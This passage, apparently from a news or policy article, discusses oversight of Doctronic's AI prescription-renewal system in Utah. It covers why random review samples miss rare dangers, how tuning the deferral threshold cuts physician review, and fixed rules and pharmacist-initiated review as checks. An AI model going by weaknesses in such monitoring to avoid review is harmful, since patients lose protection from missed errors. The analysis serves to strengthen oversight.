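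Random samples can easily miss rare dangers. If ten of Doctronic's renewals in a year were dangerous, a 5% sample would have a 60% chance of missing all ten, and a 10% sample a 35% chance.

Whoever controls the threshold for deferral also controls how many cases reviewers see. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. That may be a reasonable correction, but it would also send fewer cases to physicians. The state says its agreements are written so that companies gain nothing by escalating less. Companies still have a reason to want fewer reviews, because each one takes up a physician's time.

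Other people should therefore be able to start a review, as patients and pharmacists can in Utah. A pharmacist may know that a patient collected a conflicting medicine the week before. Fixed rules can also catch cases where the model is wrongly confident. A hospital could require a new kidney test before renewing certain medicines if the last test was more than a year ago, no matter how certain the AI was that the patient was well.
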